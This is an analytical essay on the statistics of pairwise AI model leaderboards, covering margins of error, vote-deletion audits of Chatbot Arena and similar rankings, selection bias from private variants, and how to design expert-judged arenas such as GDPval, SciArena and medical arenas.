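A better-connected graph would do little to narrow Carbon's margin of error. Even if Arena knew every opponent's rating exactly, 4,262 wins and losses against equally strong models would leave a margin of about 10 points, the same as now. To make a 7-point lead significant, Carbon would need roughly 15,000 more votes against opponents whose ratings are well measured, or about 5,800 directly against Argon.

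Carbon, the leader, was not gaining votes. Arena listed it with 4,273 votes the previous week, slightly more than it had a week later, while Argon gained about 6,400. IT之家 reported a lead of 4 points in that earlier list, and Arena reported 5 points on 18 November. The lead then grew to 7 points, although Carbon had no additional votes.

Lower in the table, even precise scores do not settle the order. In the earlier list, a Google model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a margin of error of only 3 points, yet Arena gave it a rank spread from 13th to 31st. Twenty models in that part of the table scored within 14 points of one another. The leader had about a thirtieth as many votes, but its spread ran only from first to third because it had fewer close rivals.

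Large leads can also be unreliable when votes are few. On another Arena list, the top model led by 19 points with 605 votes. It scored 1,564 ± 25 and the runner-up scored 1,545 ± 12, so the margin of error on the lead was about 28 points.

### Removing the most influential votes

A confidence interval describes how the ratings would vary if the arena drew new votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few existing votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every set of deletions would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence from the slope of the fitted ratings. They then deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check that the order changed.

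The estimate has a simple form in the electrical circuit described earlier. Send one unit of current in at model i and out at model j, and let V_ab be the voltage difference between models a and b. Deleting a vote between a and b lowers i's lead over j by about

(a's result − a's expected result) × V_ab.

In a well-connected graph, all models except i and j are at nearly the same voltage, so battles that involve neither i nor j hardly matter. Upsets matter most because their results are far from what was expected. Huang and colleagues found both patterns in their Chatbot Arena data. Every vote they deleted involved at least one of the models that changed places. The two votes that decided first place were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B.

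Deleting those two votes, 0.003% of the 57,477 in the dataset, reversed the order of the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. A similar audit in May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi's *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, needed five deletions on the same dataset. Both studies also covered basketball and tennis results and MT-Bench, in which judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 prepared questions.

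| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place, Huang and colleagues | Deletions that changed first place, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 |
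| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 |

Each number is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a smaller set that would also change the leader. The tenfold difference on WebDev Arena suggests the result can depend heavily on the search or on how the researchers prepared the data.

### Near-ties explain most of the fragility

Deleting votes at random does much less damage than deleting the votes chosen to do the most harm. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. The leader stayed the same in every trial on every dataset except the human votes from Chatbot Arena, where it stayed the same in 77 trials. When they deleted only 0.1% of those votes, the leader stayed the same 97% of the time.

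These survival rates imply that the original lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. Deleting a random 1% of votes typically moves a gap by a tenth of its standard error, yet this changed the leader in 23% of trials. The trials with 0.1% deleted imply a lead of about 0.06 standard errors. A fresh set of 57,477 votes would therefore have put the other model first almost half the time, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown a tie.

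Suppose instead that the lead had been just large enough to be significant. If an arena spread the same 57,477 votes evenly over 64 equally strong models, each model would have about 1,800 votes, and the smallest significant lead would be about 23 points. Deleting one of the leader's wins over an equal opponent narrows the lead by about 0.19 points, so reversing the order would take around 117 deletions, or 0.2% of all votes. Reversing a lead of 0.07 standard errors takes only about four deletions, or two if the deleted votes are upsets, which agrees well with what the audits found.

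For six equal models and MT-Bench's 3,355 votes, the same calculation gives 93 deletions, or 2.8%, and the audits found 92. The MT-Bench models were not equally strong, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the leader was about two standard errors ahead of the runner-up.

The slides for the first audit, Huang, Shen and colleagues' *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, cite earlier work that treats a finding as questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data changes it. That threshold is a poor fit for a large leaderboard. A significant lead passes the test with six models but fails it with 64, mainly because most votes on a long list don't involve the two leaders. With 427 equally strong models and the 9.2 million votes on Arena's November list, the smallest significant lead would be less than 5 points, and deleting about 580 votes, or 0.006%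 of the total, would reverse it.

The two decisive votes were not necessarily mistakes. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred the GPT-4 answer in both cases. But a model with a 90% chance of winning a battle should still lose one in ten, and an operator who deletes only the surprising losses will overrate it. The audit is a useful warning that the published order depends on just two votes. The remedy is to publish a tie or collect more votes.

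### Neither audit isolates connectivity

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of small gaps by removing every battle involving one of the two front-runners. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions instead of two. When they removed all the models from second to fifth place, it took 63. This supports the explanation that close rivals make first place fragile. However, each step also removed lines from the comparison graph and votes from the other models' records, so it changed more than the size of the gap.

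Oyarhoseini and colleagues go further and call graph density a key determinant of the whole ranking's stability. As evidence, they report that changing 30 influential results damaged the tennis ranking far more than the Chatbot Arena ranking. But 30 results are 11% of the tennis games and only 0.05% of the arena votes. The tennis data also averages about six games for each possible pair of its ten players, so its main weakness may be too few games rather than missing match-ups. The datasets also differ in the score gaps between competitors, and neither study varies the graph while holding those gaps and the number of votes fixed.

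To see what such a test would find, suppose all six models in the example are equally strong and each schedule has 1,500 votes. In the round robin, deleting one vote changes the gap between two models by at most about 1.2 points. In the schedule with two groups joined by only 10 votes, deleting one of those 10 moves the gap between the groups by about 39 points if they had split 5–5. A bottleneck can therefore make a ranking extremely fragile, but even without one, deleting a single vote could erase a half-point lead.

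### Audits that allow for uncertainty

Both studies repeated their tests with confidence intervals. Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks, which allow several models to tie for first. Deleting 29 of the human votes from Chatbot Arena changed which models tied for first, compared with two deletions for the simple order. WebDev Arena needed 160 deletions, and MT-Bench still needed 92.

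The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because the change only added another model to the tie. Under any rule with a cut-off, a model can narrowly miss it. One more tied model matters little to a reader who treats the tied models as roughly equal.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models had to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. For each dataset, they tested the neighbouring pair closest to meeting this standard. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the datasets, as only reversing the order.

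| Dataset | Places tested | Deletions to reverse the order | Deletions to separate the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 22nd and 23rd | 2 | 19 |
| Vision Arena | 14th and 15th | 4 | 43 |
| WebDev Arena | 12th and 13th | 3 | 342 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2nd and 3rd | 13 | 62 |

None of these tests concerns first place. The final intervals lose their usual meaning, since a 95% interval is valid only if nobody chose which votes to keep by looking at the results. The researchers also computed the intervals with a shortcut that uses only each model's own battles. Like Glicko's rating deviations, these intervals can therefore fail to reflect a bottleneck at all.

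### Removing a whole model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also deleted one model's entire record from each dataset, choosing the model whose removal they expected to disturb the ranking most. On Chatbot Arena this removed 6.2% of the votes. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed places, one of them by ten, and the top-ten list had five changes. The drop in rank correlation implies that about 1.5% of the remaining pairs changed order, so most moves must have been between models that were already close.

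The size of the gaps again seems to matter more than the amount of data lost. The deletion removed 30% of the votes on MT-Bench, and no model changed rank. It removed 0.5% of the games in the basketball data, yet 27 of the 49 remaining teams changed rank, one of them by 13 places. Deleting the same number of votes at random would be a useful comparison, because that would also reorder near-ties.

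According to the study, the best predictor of how much a model's removal matters is its connectivity, meaning the number of battles it took part in. This number had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effect, so it accounts for about a sixth of the variation. But a model can have many battles without being needed to keep the graph connected. In a round robin of 64 equal models, removing one raises the variance of the estimated gap between any two others by less than 2%, whereas removing the baseline from a star, where every battle involves the baseline, leaves no comparisons at all.

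This test is closer to erasing a model's history than to retiring the model, because Arena keeps the old battles of retired models in its fit. The researchers present the test as a simulation of retirement.

### Choosing votes that narrow an interval

The same influence calculation can help an operator decide which votes to collect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked three target models in each dataset and added 12 battles chosen to make the target model's rating more precise. The rating's interval narrowed by 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the dataset. Arena's 2024 sampling rule, restricted to battles with the target model, did slightly worse on average, and random pairs narrowed the interval by no more than 0.08%.

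The comparison with random pairs is rather one-sided, because only one random battle in 32 includes the target on a list of 64 models, so 12 random battles would usually miss it. Most of the gain comes from choosing battles that include the target, and the choice of opponent adds a little more.

The percentages are small because 12 votes are few. For a model with 1,800 votes, 12 more against equal opponents should narrow the interval by about 0.3%, and halving it would take 5,400 more. The method also relies on the shortcut that ignores the rest of the graph, so it will tend to choose the target's closest rival. That is sensible in a well-connected graph, but if the target belongs to a group with few links to the other leaders, a vote that links the group to them would be much more useful.

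### Votes from the same person or prompt

All these margins treat each vote as a separate piece of evidence. But one person may vote many times and consistently prefer long answers or a certain tone. Huang and colleagues note that this breaks an assumption behind the bootstrap intervals. If each person casts m votes on a pair of models, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of

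1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the two leading models ten times. If the votes were independent, the margin of error on the rating gap would be about 7 points. If each person's votes have a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the margin is more than 9 points, the same as for about 5,300 independent votes. The same formula applies to repeated prompts, with m as the number of votes on each prompt.

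The problem is probably smaller when an arena spreads each visitor's votes over hundreds of models, because few of those votes will compare the same two models. It could become more serious if the operator sends many extra battles to the leaders and the same regular visitors judge them. Resampling people instead of individual votes would give more accurate confidence intervals, as would limiting how many of each person's votes count toward a close pair.

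Some errors bias ratings in one direction however many people vote. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its text, vision, search and document rankings. Placing the answers at random would cancel the first bias over many votes. The second depends on which developers' models people had chosen to chat with, so more votes of the same kind would make the rating look more precise without correcting the error.

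### The best of several variants

When a model is chosen for its high score, that score overstates its strength on average. In the earlier example of 50 equally good private variants with 3,000 votes each, luck adds about 14 points to the top variant's score, because the highest of 50 chance errors averages 2.25 standard errors.

Singh and colleagues' estimate of 18 points comes from replacing 2.25 with an upper limit, √(2 ln 50), or about 2.8. Ties may explain Arena's estimate of 11 points. If 30–40% of votes are ties that count as half-wins, the standard error shrinks and the gain falls to 11 or 12 points. If each of the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues traced to Meta had 3,000 votes, the gain would be about 13 points before allowing for ties.

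Luck accounts for less of the gain when the variants' true ratings also differ. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the exact expected gain is about 47 points, of which only 4 come from luck. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain at 56 points.

If the arena keeps the winning variant's test votes, the bias fades slowly. A 14-point error after 3,000 votes falls to about 1.4 points after 27,000 more. Starting the public score from new votes would remove the bias immediately. More links in the comparison graph would not help, because the bias comes from how the developer chose the model.

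Readers also need to know whether the tested model is the one they can use. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version of Llama 4 was not tuned for the arena and so ranked "further down".

Even without private testing, luck can also decide first place. If ten equally good models each have a margin of error of 10 points, the top-ranked one will be overrated by nearly 8 points on average. On the November text list, the leader had the widest margin of error in the top ten.

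## What changes when experts judge and votes are few?

When the leading models are nearly tied, a public arena can wait for more votes, but an expert panel usually can't because every comparison takes professional time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an OpenAI benchmark of office work, estimates that an expert needs 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work by an AI model, at a wage cost of about $86. At that rate, 2,000 votes would take more than 3,600 hours and cost about $172,000.

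### Twenty models and 2,000 votes

Suppose a panel has 2,000 votes to rank 20 equally strong models. In a round robin, each of the 190 pairs gets 10 or 11 votes. The variance of any rating gap is 4 × 19/2,000, or 0.038, which gives a standard error of 34 Elo points.

In a star schedule, one of the 20 models is the baseline, and each of the other 19 meets it about 105 times. The standard error is again 34 points for the gap between a model and the baseline, but it is 48 points for the gap between two of the other models. The smallest significant gap between two such models is therefore 94 points, compared with 66 in the round robin. Matching the round robin would take another 2,000 votes, which would cost $172,000. With the 9.2 million votes on Arena's November list, the choice between these schedules changed the standard error by only about a point.

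With far fewer results than this, no schedule can produce a useful ranking. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game that language models play one on one. The June 2026 results cover 54 matches among 15 models, with 3 to 15 per model, so at least 51 of the 105 possible pairs never met. Even if the models were equally strong and the matches were evenly spread, the rating gap between two models would have a standard error of about 177 points.

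GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, so Ford's condition fails, and any finite Bradley–Terry rating for GPT-5.5 comes from the software's settings. Ricci calls the ranking preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the players swapping sides. That would take 2,100 matches and still leave a standard error of about 28 points.

### A star around a human professional

GDPval uses a star schedule with a human at the centre. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied solutions. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models with the professional's. Each of seven models produced three solutions per task, and three experts graded each solution, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The headline results use only these comparisons with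 the human, so they include no direct votes between models.

This schedule makes sense because the comparison with a professional is useful on its own. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, a figure readers can understand without a rating model. A star also makes it easier to add a model later, since the new model needs votes only against the baseline. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's economic value per unit of energy, reuses the GDPval tasks and human solutions in this way, with an AI model as the judge.

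Even so, a pure star is not the most precise way to measure gaps to the baseline. In the example with 20 models, the panel could move some votes to the other pairs:

| Schedule | Votes per baseline pair | Votes per other pair | Standard error, model against baseline (points) | Standard error, two other models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 105 | 0 | 34 | 48 |
| Round robin | 10.5 | 10.5 | 34 | 34 |
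| Mixed | 40 | 7 | 28 | 37 |

The mixed schedule beats the star in both columns. The votes between other models help because they add indirect comparisons with the baseline. But the calculation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and a panel that distrusts that model may prefer the star's direct win rates.

Expert panels can collect some of these extra comparisons with little added effort. GDPval's graders could rank more than two pieces of work at once. When an expert reads the brief and ranks the human's work alongside work from three models, the ranking gives six pairwise results, three of them between models. The results are not independent, but they take much less expert time than six separate sessions.

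The GDPval votes are not independent either. Two experts grading the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. Random votes would agree 50% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely, and on that assumption the correlation between votes is roughly 0.4. If only the three votes on the same solution are correlated, a model's 1,980 votes are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. If all nine votes on a task are equally correlated, the 1,980 votes are equivalent to about 470 independent ones.

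GPT-5 beat the professional in 39.0% of comparisons, o3 in 35.2%, o4-mini in 29.1% and GPT-4o in 12.5%. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to these rates and count ties as losses, GPT-5 is about 28 points above o3, o3 about 49 above o4-mini, and o4-mini about 183 above GPT-4o. The margin of error on each of the first two gaps is between about 30 and 48 points, depending on how the votes are correlated. It may be somewhat smaller because the models did the same tasks, so an unusually good human solution lowered all their win rates. GPT-5's lead over o3 is therefore doubtful, but GPT-4o is clearly last.

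The star also can't show how two models with different strengths would do against each other. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for its accuracy. An expert choosing directly between the two might weigh look and accuracy differently from one comparing each model's work with a human's.

A fixed baseline becomes less useful as models get further ahead of it. When a model wins 90% of its comparisons with the human, each vote provides only 36% as much information as a vote between equals. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human with increasingly strong models. The operator would then have to compare the old and new baselines, because every comparison between earlier and later models would depend on the estimated gap between them. With 500 votes between the two baselines, that estimate alone would have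 a standard error of about 16 points.

AI judges could make all these comparisons affordable, but their votes are weaker evidence than those of experts. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader is based on GPT-5 and matched the experts less well on work from strong OpenAI models. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three small AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. AI judges can agree because they share a bias, so a panel of them still needs human votes to correct it.

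### SciArena

For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers to compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The researchers came from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. The site later counted votes from other users who agreed to its terms and passed checks for unusual voting.

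A voter typed in a question, and the site retrieved relevant passages from published papers. It gave the same passages to two models drawn at random, and the voter chose between their answers, which cited the papers. The site removed most formatting so that voters would judge the content. Drawing models at random gives a well-connected graph, at least among models that were on the site at the same time.

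By 30 June 2025, the researchers had cast 13,204 votes on 23 models, an average of about 52 per possible pair. Zhao and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used 100 bootstrap samples to estimate the intervals. The last column below gives approximate margins, calculated from the number of battles assuming all opponents were equally strong.

| Model | Battles | Rating | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
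|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 694 | 1,172.5 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 912 | 1,080.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 800 | 1,063.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 814 | 1,061.9 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 1,257 | 1,053.9 | 19 |

o3 leads the second-place model by 92 points, and the margin of error on that gap is about 35 points, so its lead is secure. The next four models are too close to rank reliably. Across the full list, the margins range from about 17 points for a model with 1,586 battles to 37 for one with 332.

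By January 2026, SciArena had 20,832 votes, but they were spread over 47 models, so the average number of votes per pair fell to 19. If the votes had been evenly spread, the margin of error on the rating gap between two models would have risen from about 28 points to 32, even though total votes had grown by more than half. An expert arena that wants precise ratings may have to limit how many models it accepts.

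The site closed in July 2026, with o3 still first. The closing notice on Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), a post by the research institute that hosted the site, gives a total of 3,919 votes from 1,693 users. This is far below the January total, probably because it leaves out the recruited researchers' votes. These users averaged 2.3 votes each, too few to replace the panel, whose members had cast about 129 each by June 2025.

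To check the votes, Zhao and colleagues had a second expert from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was highest in healthcare (87%) and lowest in the humanities and social sciences (78%). When experts rejudged their own comparisons at least two weeks later, they gave the same answer 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91.

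Two experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, while experts repeated their own earlier choices 94% of the time. The gap suggests that experts have lasting differences in taste or knowledge, since careless voting alone would make the two rates about equal. However, some experts may have remembered their first answers. In a separate test without ties, the best AI judge, o3, matched the human choice only 65% of the time.

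Agreement also depends on how different the answers are, so these rates don't show that SciArena's experts were more reliable than GDPval's. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Agreement is therefore likely to be lower for the leading models, whose order is most in doubt.

### Two medical arenas

MedArena lets clinicians ask their own questions and compare two randomly chosen models. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models by November 2025, or about 24 votes per pair of models and 4 per clinician. If the votes were spread evenly across pairs, the margin of error on the rating gap between two models would be about 57 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led with a Bradley–Terry rating of 1,110, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last with an Elo rating of 848. The votes can probably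 separate these two, but not models ranked next to each other.

When Wu and colleagues adjusted for style, such as bold text and lists, the leader fell to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. They still describe the rankings as stable because the ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96. That correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak models, so it can stay high even when the top three change places.

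A larger medical arena, MOOVE, has more than enough votes for a precise ranking, but not all of its models did the same tasks. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes on 13 models by at least 736 clinicians in 76 specialties, an average of about 344 votes per possible pair. If the votes were spread evenly across pairs, each rating would have a margin of error of about 10 points, but the published margins are about 16 to 29 points. The votes were probably spread unevenly, or not all of them were used to fit the ratings.

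On this ranking, GPT-OSS-120B led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16 points, which is within the margin of error, and both were clearly ahead of third place. Clinicians scored the answers separately for harmlessness, and 18% of the scores for GPT-OSS-120B indicated a clinically meaningful problem, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in the preference ranking. The two models did not answer the same mix of questions, so these rates are not a fair safety comparison, but they suggest that a precise ranking by preference can be a poor guide to safety.

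### Specialists can split the graph

In MOOVE, only five of the ranked models have results for electrocardiograms. Votes on those tasks help rank the five against one another but provide no direct evidence about the other models. The estimated gap between the two groups depends on the text questions that both answered. Without those questions, a single ranking of both groups would be meaningless, however many cardiologists voted.

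The separate accuracy scores are hard to compare because they average over different tasks for different models. All five models with electrocardiogram results had lower average accuracy than every other ranked model. Much of that difference could come from the images, which clinicians found especially hard for the models. Pairwise votes avoid this problem when both models answer the same question.

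Suppose a legal panel and a medical panel each judge 10 of the 20 models in the earlier example. If only 40 of the 2,000 votes compare models from different groups, spread evenly, the standard error of the gap between two models in different groups is 63 points. If 400 of the 2,000 votes do, it falls to 36, close to the round robin's 34. The standard error of a gap within a group stays at about 33.

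A connected graph still doesn't make one ranking suitable for every field. In SciArena, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 65 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 in the natural sciences but 83 points behind in healthcare. If each discipline had a quarter of the votes, this 147-point swing would be about three standard errors. Luck may account for part of it, since it is one of the more striking contrasts in the table. Still, a panel with more healthcare researchers could well have ranked the two models differently.

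### Separating judges from models

A judge's taste can bias a pairwise ranking, but her strictness doesn't, because it applies equally to both answers. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and both write longer answers than the baseline. One judge, who likes long answers, compares A with the baseline and chooses A 60% of the time. Another judge, who doesn't care about length, compares B with the baseline and chooses B 50% of the time. The fitted ratings put A 70 points above B.

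The remedy is for both judges to compare both models with the baseline. If each judge splits her votes evenly between the two pairs, A and B each beat the baseline 55% of the time, so they tie. The first judge still prefers long answers, but this now helps both models equally.

On a panel of 20 judges with 100 votes each, every judge can see each of the 20 models ten times, against ten different opponents. Each judge's graph is then connected, and the panel can still give every pair 10 or 11 votes. This requires no extra votes. Specialists can keep to questions from their own field, as long as all the models answer those questions. If some models can't do a field's tasks, the panel needs either other questions that every model can answer or separate rankings.

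Overlap prevents one judge's taste from affecting only some of the models, but a small panel may still have unusual tastes as a whole. Suppose each judge cast unlimited votes, and the gap they found between two models varied from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 80 points. With ten judges, the average gap would still have a standard error of 25 points. With 40 judges, it would be 13 points. When both are possible, recruiting more judges is therefore better than asking each judge for more votes.

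Some judges should also see the same answers, as in SciArena's check. If a second expert repeats 100 comparisons, which is 5% of a 2,000-vote budget, the panel can estimate how often its experts agree to within about 8 percentage points. The repeated votes still help the ranking a little. If two votes on the same pair of answers have a correlation of 0.4, together they are worth about 1.4 votes on separate pairs. The operator can then refit the ranking, leaving out one judge at a time. If leaving out one cardiologist changes the leader, the panel needs more cardiologists before it names a winner.
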